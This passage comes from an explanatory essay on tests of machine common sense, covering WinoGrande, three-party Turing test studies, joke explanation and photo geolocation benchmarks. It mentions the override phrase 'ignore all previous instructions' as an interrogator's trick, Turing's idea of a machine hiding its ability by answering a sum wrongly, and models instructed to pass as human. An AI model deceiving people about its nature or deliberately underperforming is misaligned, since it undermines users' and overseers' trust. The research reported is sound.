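People scored between 92% and 96.5% in the most careful comparisons. GPT-3 came within two points of RoBERTa, although OpenAI had trained it to predict text and had not fine-tuned it on pronouns.

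### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and his team suspected that models were solving schemas for the wrong reasons, so they built a much larger set and tried to remove the giveaways. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences around randomly assigned topics. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

The team then used a filtering program called AfLite to find giveaways that people would miss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and used it to turn each of the others into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and threw out questions that at least three-quarters of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this, removing up to 500 questions at a time, until few such questions remained. One discarded question was about a monkey that loved balls and ignored blocks because it found them "exciting" or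 "dull". A program can answer it by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey likes.

The final benchmark has 12,282 questions. People got 94% of the test questions right and RoBERTa 79.1%. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the words next to the blank scored 50%, no better than guessing.

People did not keep this lead. By 2021, the fine-tuned model UNICORN had reached 91.3%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% after seeing a few examples. As of October 2026, the top entry in a table kept by AnotherWrapper, a website that tracks model scores, was still Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, at 88.5%. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, so the most likely explanation is that developers no longer report WinoGrande scores.

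The benchmark also has flaws. According to the retrospective, many of its questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man as bipolar and another with anxiety, and the reader must say who had terrible nerves, which takes only word association. More seriously, AfLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept its twin. By the retrospective's count, 56% of the final questions have no twin. These questions lack the protection that made Levesque's design clever, since a rule that ignores the special word can do better than chance on them.

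### Who saw it coming

Several researchers had told the designers that their test might be passed without much progress on common sense. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the challenge and learn nothing about understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands. Two months later, Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked whether she and her co-authors would be convinced that a machine was intelligent if it passed. In 2013, several people, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, and in 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers always learn to game a narrow test.

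Kocijan and colleagues write that all five "turned out to be correct". Vid Kocijan had himself been the graduate student of Hovy's prediction.

This seems a little too generous to the critics. They were right that a machine could pass without settling whether it had common sense, but Hofstadter expected the winning methods to be tricks for one narrow kind of problem. The programs that best fit that description did badly in 2016. Pretraining on general text, which was not designed for pronouns, worked instead. Hovy's graduate student also had a lot of help from a model that Google had already trained, and GPT-2 had come within two points of his score without being trained on pronoun problems.

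### The four lessons, tested

The retrospective concludes that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. It draws four lessons from this.

One lesson is to be careful with proxy tests. The designers had argued that solving schemas would show common sense, and that common sense would bring intelligent behaviour. They now thought both steps had failed. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested how well such scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 23 openly available models on WinoGrande and three other commonsense benchmarks, and then on eight tasks that should need the same ability, such as recognising an indirect request or keeping track of what a character wrongly believes.

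The models ranked in nearly the same order on WinoGrande as on the false-belief task, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical order). But across all the benchmarks, only performance on false beliefs and on a task about physical changes in a story was reliably predictable. Once the researchers allowed for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. A high commonsense score may therefore mainly reflect a model's general ability. However, the study included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models were also fairly old, and some of the tasks had only a few dozen questions.

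The retrospective also warns against assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do it. This is a good answer to the 2012 argument, which held that background knowledge was the only sensible explanation of people's success and assumed that machines would need it too. But the warning applies equally to the sceptics, because if a machine may use a different method, learning from text statistics does not show that it lacks common sense. A model that reliably gets both versions of new trophy sentences right must contain something that serves the same function as knowing that large things don't fit into small containers.

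Sceptics could fairly say that a model might be able to use this only for pronouns. The retrospective cites experiments from 2021 in which scores dropped significantly once researchers marked the answers more strictly and corrected for giveaways and for knowledge picked up in training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that those experiments covered fine-tuned models. The results did not establish anything about models like GPT-3.

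Another lesson is that a test set should cover as much of its subject as possible. The schemas contained almost nothing about what one person thinks another believes, nothing about ethical choices, and very little about crafts or farming. The authors thought language models would probably have solved schemas on these subjects too. If so, wider coverage would have made the test fairer, but language models would still have beaten it.

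The last lesson is that tests that are easy to mark, especially multiple-choice tests, tend to be easy to pass for the wrong reasons. In the HellaSwag benchmark, for example, models choose which of four endings best continues an everyday scene. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which models often picked the same ending after the researchers replaced the scene with irrelevant text, so they were evidently choosing by the endings alone.

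Levesque's group decided against asking for explanations because they saw no clear way to grade them. Later researchers tried it and found that even when models chose the right noun, they often could not pick the correct reason from a list. The retrospective therefore recommends longer tasks that machines answer in their own words. At the time, hardly any commonsense benchmarks worked this way.

### Common sense in 2025 and 2026

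Such tests are practical now, partly because a language model can mark the answers. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, put 100 short questions to eight models and let them answer freely. One question was whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Many models recommend walking to nearby places, but here that would leave the car behind. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered correctly 80.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

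The results varied a lot by type of question. Across all models, accuracy averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth and 40% on questions like the one about the rental car, which supports the advice about coverage. Extra reasoning added only about three points and made some categories worse. Models were also less steady than their averages suggest, as Claude Opus 4.6 got just 74% of the questions right on every attempt. (Tang describes ten attempts per question but counts 300 responses per model, which would be three.)

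BrainBench probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Tang drew the categories from mistakes that models were already known to make, and did not formally measure how people do on the questions, which matters because people may do worse than assumed. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do, and argued that the earlier work had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People tended to struggle with the same questions as the weaker models.

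SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* includes a human average of 83.7%, although it comes from only nine people. The benchmark has over 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. By November 2026 the best model listed, Claude Fable, had reached 81.9%, about four questions short of the human average. A year earlier Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 76.4%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, had scored 41.7%.

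These are multiple-choice questions, so the retrospective's objection still applies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reproduces the standard prompt, which tells the model to pick "the most realistic answer" out of six. That is a useful hint because some of the questions are trick questions. The speed of the improvement is also typical. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that were meant to be hard for years.

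Familiar wording can still mislead language models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often giving the well-known solution to the original puzzle. Asking them to reason in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

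The retrospective was right that beating the Winograd Schema Challenge did not demonstrate common sense. RoBERTa scored 90.1% but could not have answered Tang's questions, because it filled in blanks and did not hold conversations. However, the retrospective's doubt that the language models' success was even progress towards the larger problem now looks wrong. Pretraining on general text, which accounted for most of that success in 2019 and 2020, is also the foundation of the models that have nearly caught up with people on SimpleBench.

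Their other doubt, whether models can use common sense consistently, has held up better. Tang thinks the models generally know that a car has to be present for someone to return it, but fail to apply this when the question sounds like one about walking distance. The translation programs that translated two male nurses as women seem to have made a similar mistake.

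## Did passing for human in conversation, or explaining a joke, settle anything?

Levesque and his colleagues designed their pronoun problems to replace the Turing test. That test is still much better known, and language models have now passed it in its usual form. The researchers who tested the models think the test measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. People also thought only a general intelligence could explain a joke, and language models began doing so in 2022.

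### Turing's test and his prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Researchers now usually run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

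Turing understood that a machine might have to hide some of its abilities. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent waits about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

Turing also predicted, in a passage Walsh quotes, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Many people have since treated this as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was only a forecast for around the year 2000, while the test itself compares the machine with the human impersonator. Turing was much more cautious about a harder version with no questions barred. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance at it.

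Yampolskiy and others treated the Turing test as the defining AI-complete problem because the interrogator can ask anything. But a real interrogator asks only a handful of questions, and a machine can pass by handling those. Yampolskiy's argument applies to the test in principle, and much less to a five-minute chat.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced a third of the judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. This persona gave judges a reason to excuse the program's bad English and gaps in knowledge. In a transcript that Walsh reproduces, a judge who took the program for human asked about its local weather, and it replied that talking about the weather was a waste of time.

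This was a false alarm, because the organisers had used Turing's forecast as a pass mark and the program passed mostly by changing the subject. Walsh notes that entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, had used the same tricks for years. He suggested 30-minute conversations, and a pass mark of 50% when the judge compares a machine directly with a person.

### The three-party experiments

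*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first experiments in which a machine met that 50% standard. The first results were released in 2025. In an earlier test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked to one partner at a time. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but took real people for humans more often. The three-party version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

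Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that speed wouldn't give it away. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

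The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and details about the game. The persona set added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

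The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. If they could not tell the difference, this would be about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
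| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did not choose it as the human significantly less often than chance would predict. Interrogators who were guessing would also produce a score of 50%, but the ELIZA result provides a check, because they would have chosen ELIZA half the time too. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is not very convincing, since 45% of 108 games is also compatible with a true rate below 40%. GPT-4.5's result is much stronger, because interrogators chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

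A score of 73% is odd in a test of whether two things are indistinguishable, because an interrogator who always picked the witness that seemed *less* human would have correctly identified the person in 73% of GPT-4.5's games. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others in a short chat, and that a machine needs only to seem more human than most people. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

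### How much did the instructions matter?

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, and undergraduates could reliably tell both language models from people. This suggests that the models could act like a person but could not work out what kind of person would be convincing. Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed, since every program depends on human instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right as far as the test goes, but it means the researchers who wrote the persona deserve part of the credit for the 73% result.

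A later experiment mostly removed this objection. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned test to a language model and asked it to write the instructions itself. Its instructions were to act as an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, sometimes avoids a question and doesn't understand everything too quickly. ChatGPT 5.2 then used these instructions in Finnish with Finnish judges. The researchers had predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

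The model passed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. Judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 interim judgements for which they gave this reason were right. The experiment was small, though, and its results are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

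### Short talks, untrained judges and imitation

Five minutes is too short to find out much about someone, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute games and 205 people from Prolific. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Prolific participants had chosen LLaMa in 65% of its five-minute games. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

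The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, mainly because everyone played judge and witness at once, but judges asked only about five questions each. No experiment has yet let judges question a current model continuously for an hour or more.

The judges were also amateurs. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. This is only weak evidence that expertise would not help, because the researchers did not recruit specialists, pay people for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for disrupting chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either method, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. A trained panel would presumably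 use such methods all the time.

The most serious objection is that the test rewards imitation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by citing style and the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Even ELIZA won some games because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot be the whole explanation, since a machine has to seem more human than a real person in about half of its games. Passing shows that the models are good at conversation, but not that they have the broad abilities Yampolskiy had in mind. Bergen more or less agrees, telling Dolan (2026) in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

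A general intelligence could also fail the test. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, even though it could write essays and computer programs, which ELIZA could not.

Results also depend on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, human judges were right 73% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and guessing where people would look in an image. They found that the gap between people and machines was getting smaller.

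### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The best-known bet on the Turing test sets a much higher standard. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

- A committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. One committee member represents each side and a third is neutral.
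- Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Candidates may invent a life story. People who have enhanced their intelligence with machines may not take part.

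In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mostly from experience. He said that much of what they know about having a body, perceiving things and feeling emotions is never written down, so a machine could not learn it from books, and a smart judge would expose the machine by asking about it. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, because he believed the exam relied on remembering facts.

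Kurzweil replied that no set of tricks could get a machine without fully human intelligence through a properly designed test. He expected engineers to build an intelligent machine by scanning the brain and copying its methods, after which the machine would educate itself by reading. Both men thought the test required general intelligence, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build a machine that had it in time.

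The recent experiments count against Kapor's argument. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. There may still be gaps. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test with rock climbers in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, but wrong that it would first need a copy of the brain.

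Nobody had won the bet as of April 2026. Kurzweil did not claim that Goostman had won it for him. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a computer an 85% chance of passing under the bet's rules before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The published experiments do not meet those rules, mainly because the bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge time to check for consistency and return to a weak answer.

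### Why researchers called humour AI-complete

In about half of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators probed social and emotional qualities, including humour. Researchers who wrote joke programs had long before called humour AI-complete. Oliviero Stock and Carlo Strapparava used the term in a 2003 paper on computational humour. They considered humour one of the most sophisticated forms of human intelligence and thought that modelling it fully would be as hard as the hardest problems in AI.

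The reasoning about jokes resembles Bar-Hillel's about translation. A joke usually leads the listener to expect one thing, then supplies another that fits in an unexpected way. To get it, the listener needs the background knowledge behind both readings, which the joke almost never includes. In 2012, Andrej Karpathy made much the same argument about a funny photograph.

Stock and Strapparava did not think every joke needed all this. Their own program, HAHAcronym, invented mock expansions of acronyms by finding words that kept the initials but came from a contrasting subject, such as religion in place of technology. It turned MIT into the "Mythical Institute of Theology". In the 1990s another program, JAPE, had used a dictionary and a few templates to produce riddles such as "What do you call a murderer with fibre? A cereal killer." Making some kinds of pun was therefore never AI-complete,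 and the label applied to humour in general.

### Explaining jokes and writing them

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and showed it explaining jokes. The researchers gave it two jokes with explanations as examples, then a new joke to explain. In one of the new jokes, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that TPUs are a type of computer chip, and that a "pod" can be a group of these chips or a group of whales.

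The researchers had written the test jokes themselves, so PaLM could not simply have repeated an explanation from the web. But they published only a few selected examples, which cannot show how often PaLM failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that explaining why a joke is funny had always been his test of whether such systems really understood. He said this only after a machine had explained jokes, whereas Stock and Strapparava had stated their position in 2003.

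In 2023, Jack Hessel and colleagues tested models' understanding of jokes more carefully, using *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest. When asked to pick a cartoon's caption from five choices, people were right 94% of the time, and the best model that worked from the image itself was right 62% of the time. The researchers also gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the cartoons and asked it to explain the winning jokes. Human judges preferred a person's explanation in more than two-thirds of comparisons. Models in 2023 could therefore often explain roughly why a joke worked, but they missed things that people noticed.

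Newer models did better. HumorBench, which Reuben Narad and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether an explanation of a cartoon's caption includes the elements that experts consider essential. Models that were better at science and mathematics also tended to explain the captions better, even when their additional reasoning training had included no humour. This fits Stock and Strapparava's view that understanding a joke draws on general abilities.

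But another 2025 study, by Alessandro Zangari and colleagues, found that small changes could mislead models about puns. Replacing the word that has a double meaning with a word that has only one removes the joke, but models often still called the sentence a pun, and sometimes invented a second meaning to justify this. Good explanations of real jokes can therefore make a model seem more capable than it is, because a test made up only of jokes doesn't check whether the model notices when there is no joke.

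Writing good jokes is a separate skill from explaining them, and the results depend on whom the models are compared with. In a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, readers found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those most ordinary people wrote for the same tasks. But when Piotr Mirowski and colleagues asked twenty professional comedians to write with language models in 2023, many found the material bland and unoriginal. In a 2025 experiment by Zhikun Wu and colleagues, memes captioned entirely by a language model were funnier on average than those captioned by people, but people wrote the funniest ones.

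## How do models work out where a photograph was taken, and how well?

Image geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken. People do it with the same kind of wide background knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a translator needed. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, a world champion at the online game GeoGuessr, located a country road from a picture. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or to Galicia, the Spanish region just north of it. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

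In 2008 a program could work out where a photograph was taken, with limited success, without any information about what a roof or a tree is. By 2023 a specialised program was beating professional GeoGuessr players, and general language models have since reached a similar level.

### Matching a photograph against a database

Hays and Efros (2008), in *IM2GPS*, made the first attempt to work out where a photograph was taken, anywhere on Earth. They collected about 6.5 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that had GPS coordinates and a geographical keyword, such as the name of a country or city. Requiring a keyword excluded many pictures that gave no clue to location, since people rarely label photos of things like pets with a place name.

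The program reduced each picture to lists of numbers describing its general appearance. These included a copy shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, counts of colours and textures, the angles and lengths of straight lines, and a rough map of which parts were ground, sky or upright surfaces. For a new photograph, it computed the same lists, found the most similar picture in the database and returned that picture's coordinates.

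The system placed 16% of 237 test photographs within 200 km of the right location, compared with about 1% for a random pick from the database. Efros told Carnegie Mellon University, where he and Hays worked, that he had not expected a photograph's overall appearance to reveal so much about its location. Some of the matches were absurd, such as the Sydney Opera House with a hotel in Mississippi (*Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos*, 2008).

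Hays and Efros (2015), in *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, looked into why the method worked. In 58% of the successful cases, the matching picture showed the same scene, such as a particular aircraft in a museum or a bridge in Portugal. They had hoped the program would pick up subtle differences in vegetation or architecture, but rarely saw it do so. They concluded that its advantage over people was "its large visual memory", and expected further progress to come from higher-level reasoning about things like writing, clothing and plant species.

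### Dividing the globe into cells

The next big improvement, *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016), used no explicit reasoning of that kind. It divided the Earth's surface into 26,263 cells and trained a neural network on 91 million photographs to assign each cell a probability that a picture came from there. The software kept splitting cells until none contained more than 10,000 of the training photographs, so cells were small in cities and large in the countryside. It then dropped cells with fewer than 50 photographs.

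A photograph of a fjord could come from Norway or New Zealand. A network that assigns probabilities to cells can divide the probability between the two countries. One that outputs a single latitude and longitude can't express this uncertainty, and might even produce a compromise far from both.

PlaNet's trained network took up 377 megabytes, or about four bytes for each training photograph. That is too little space to store the pictures and look them up, so the network must have learned something more general about what places look like.

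Weyand and his team also tested PlaNet at GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a scene from Google Street View and mark the place on a map. It played 50 rounds against ten well-travelled people, with everyone limited to a still view. PlaNet won 28 rounds, which could easily be luck, but its median error was about half theirs (1,132 km against 2,321 km). The people could read signs and knew which countries drive on the left, while PlaNet had learned only from pixels and coordinates. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't need general intelligence to do the task as well as an ordinary traveller.

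Researchers then refined the cells and the training. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) describes one program that did better by first sorting photographs into natural, urban and indoor scenes.

### PIGEON, from pixels to coordinates

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, combined cells with matching. Their system, which began as a class project at Stanford University, takes four Street View pictures of a place, each facing a different direction. It builds on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images and their captions. The team trained CLIP further on captions they generated from geographical data, which gave, for example, the region, the climate and the side of the road people drive on. Their 2,203 cells follow the borders of countries and districts, because signs and road markings often change at a border.

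Suppose that PIGEON receives four pictures of Casapu's road in Galicia. The probabilities below are invented, but the steps are the real ones.

1. Software crops each picture to a square of 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP cuts the square into 576 patches and turns the whole picture into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. PIGEON averages the four embeddings.
2. A final layer of the network uses the averaged embedding to compute a probability for every cell. Say that a cell in northern Portugal gets 40% and one in Galicia gets 35%.
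3. PIGEON keeps the five most probable cells. In each one, it compares the new embedding with those of clusters of training pictures and finds the closest match.
4. It turns the closeness of these matches into a second set of probabilities. If the Galician match is better, it might get 50% and the Portuguese one 30%.
5. PIGEON multiplies the two sets. Galicia scores 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 and Portugal 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so Galicia wins.
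6. The output is the coordinates of the most similar training location in the winning cluster.

PIGEON can only predict places from its training set of 100,000 locations. Matching each photograph to one of these places raised the share of predictions within 1 km of the true location from 1.3% to 4.8%.

PIGEON's training also took distance into account. PlaNet's training had treated every wrong cell as equally wrong, even if it was next to the right one. The Stanford team instead gave each cell *i* a target weight of

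exp(−(*d*ᵢ − *d*₀) / 75),

where *d*ᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell *i*, and *d*₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell has a weight of 1. If its centre is 20 km away and a neighbour's centre is 95 km away, the neighbour has a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. A cell 1,000 km away has a weight of practically zero. The network thus learned that confusing Galicia with northern Portugal is a much smaller mistake than confusing it with Chile.

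### Points, distances and the match against a professional

GeoGuessr converts the error into points. The company does not publish its formula, but Haas and his team worked out from recorded games that on the world map it is approximately

points = 5,000 × exp(−*d* / 1,492.7),

where *d* is the error in kilometres. If PIGEON's answer in the example were 60 km off, it would get about 4,803 points.

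The table shows the points for five standard distances and how often each system's answers fell within them. The first three systems were tested on the 237 photographs from 2008. PIGEOTTO is a version of PIGEON for single photographs, and the Stanford team trained it on about 4.5 million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. PIGEON was tested on 5,000 Street View locations.

| Distance | Rough scale | Points | Improved IM2GPS | PlaNet | PIGEOTTO | PIGEON |
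|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | 4,997 | 2.5% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| 25 km | City | 4,917 | 21.9% | 24.5% | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| 200 km | Region | 4,373 | 32.1% | 37.6% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| 750 km | Country | 3,025 | 35.4% | 53.6% | 82.3% | 94.5% |
| 2,500 km | Continent | 937 | 51.9% | 71.3% | 91.1% | 98.6% |

The team then entered PIGEON in 458 GeoGuessr duels against people who did not know they were playing a program. Its typical error was lower than that of Champion Division players, the top 0.01%. Finally, it played one of the world's leading professionals and won all six games.

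The results are convincing, and the conditions arguably favoured the people. Human players could move along the street to look for signs, while PIGEON had only four pictures. Only 1.8% of the locations in the duels were within 100 metres of a place in its training set. But PIGEON could only locate photographs, so its success is weak evidence about general intelligence.

### General multimodal models

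A general multimodal model writes its answer as ordinary text, including any coordinates, without using a grid of map cells or a database of pictures. Its knowledge of bollards and eucalyptus presumably comes from its general training on text and images.

*Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes ETHAN, a system that uses prompts to guide a vision-language model in locating photographs. It averaged 4,550 points at the game GeoGuessr, against 4,120 for its human opponents. OpenAI's o3 became known for this skill in April 2025. That month, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, wrote that models had "improved dramatically" since 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bellingcat ran 500 tests that June. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, but Google Lens, an image-search tool,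 still beat most of the language models.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* explains that reverse image search makes a digital fingerprint of a picture's colours and shapes and looks for matches, much as IM2GPS did. Chatbots instead mostly describe the picture in words and use that description to search the web.

Specialised models can still outperform general ones. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes results for IM2GPS3k, a larger successor to the 2008 test. GPT-5.2 placed 38% of the photographs within 25 km, 49% within 200 km and 62% within 750 km. PIGEOTTO, a specialised model, had placed 37%, 54% and 72% three years earlier. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of photographs, as GPT-5.2 placed only 18% within 25 km on another set, EarthWhere.

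Accuracy also depends on the type of image. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that GeoVista, a small open model, named the right city for 79% of the panoramas, 72% of the ordinary photographs and 45% of the satellite images in a benchmark called GeoBench. The article also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 79% of all the images, and GPT-5 for 67%.

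### Reasoning, prompts and web search

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without extended reasoning on 500 GeoGuessr scenes. GPT-5, a reasoning model, named the right country 88% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, since the two models differ in many other ways.

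In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran better-controlled experiments, changing one condition at a time. Their models explored Street View by turning the camera, zooming and moving along the road, with up to 40 steps for each location. The team then gave 13 of the models a web search tool. Search improved the scores of seven models on rounds from professional GeoGuessr finals, but only four on locations the team had chosen itself.

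Search helped most when a model would otherwise have declined to answer. It raised Kimi K2.5's average on the professional rounds from 2,016 to 3,999 points. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 of these rounds because it used up its steps searching. The best models evidently do not depend on finding the answer online.

Most models scored higher when they couldn't move. They had more steps left in which to answer, and a single viewpoint was enough for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the professional rounds rose from 4,352 to 4,646 points. In one of these runs without movement, it typically looked at less than a third of the scene and never tilted the camera.

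The prompt had a large effect on scores because it let models answer "I do not know", which earns no points, while any guess earns some. GPT-5.2 declined so often that it averaged 1,243 points on the team's own locations, but it averaged 4,324 when it answered. Low scores on this benchmark therefore often reflect caution or bad planning rather than poor knowledge of geography.

### Models against people

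The leading models are now far better than ordinary players at working out where a photograph was taken. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience over 380 rounds. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, and the leading models did better.

The comparison with experts is closer. In the tests by Talreja and colleagues, three top players, including Casapu, named the right country 90%, 97% and 97% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 91% of the time. All three players co-wrote the paper, and they occasionally used aids that the models did not have, such as the game's compass.

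Mao and colleagues took their professional rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship in 2023 and 2024. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of about 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8's best result, 4,646 points without moving, is equivalent to about 110 km. Taking the better of two guesses makes the human score higher than either player's own average. The finalists also had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had plenty of steps but no map. On this evidence, the best model was close to the best players but probably still slightly behind.

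Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) describes a test on 6,000 Flickr photographs in which the models had no search or other tools.

| Model or player group | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | Not given |
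| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

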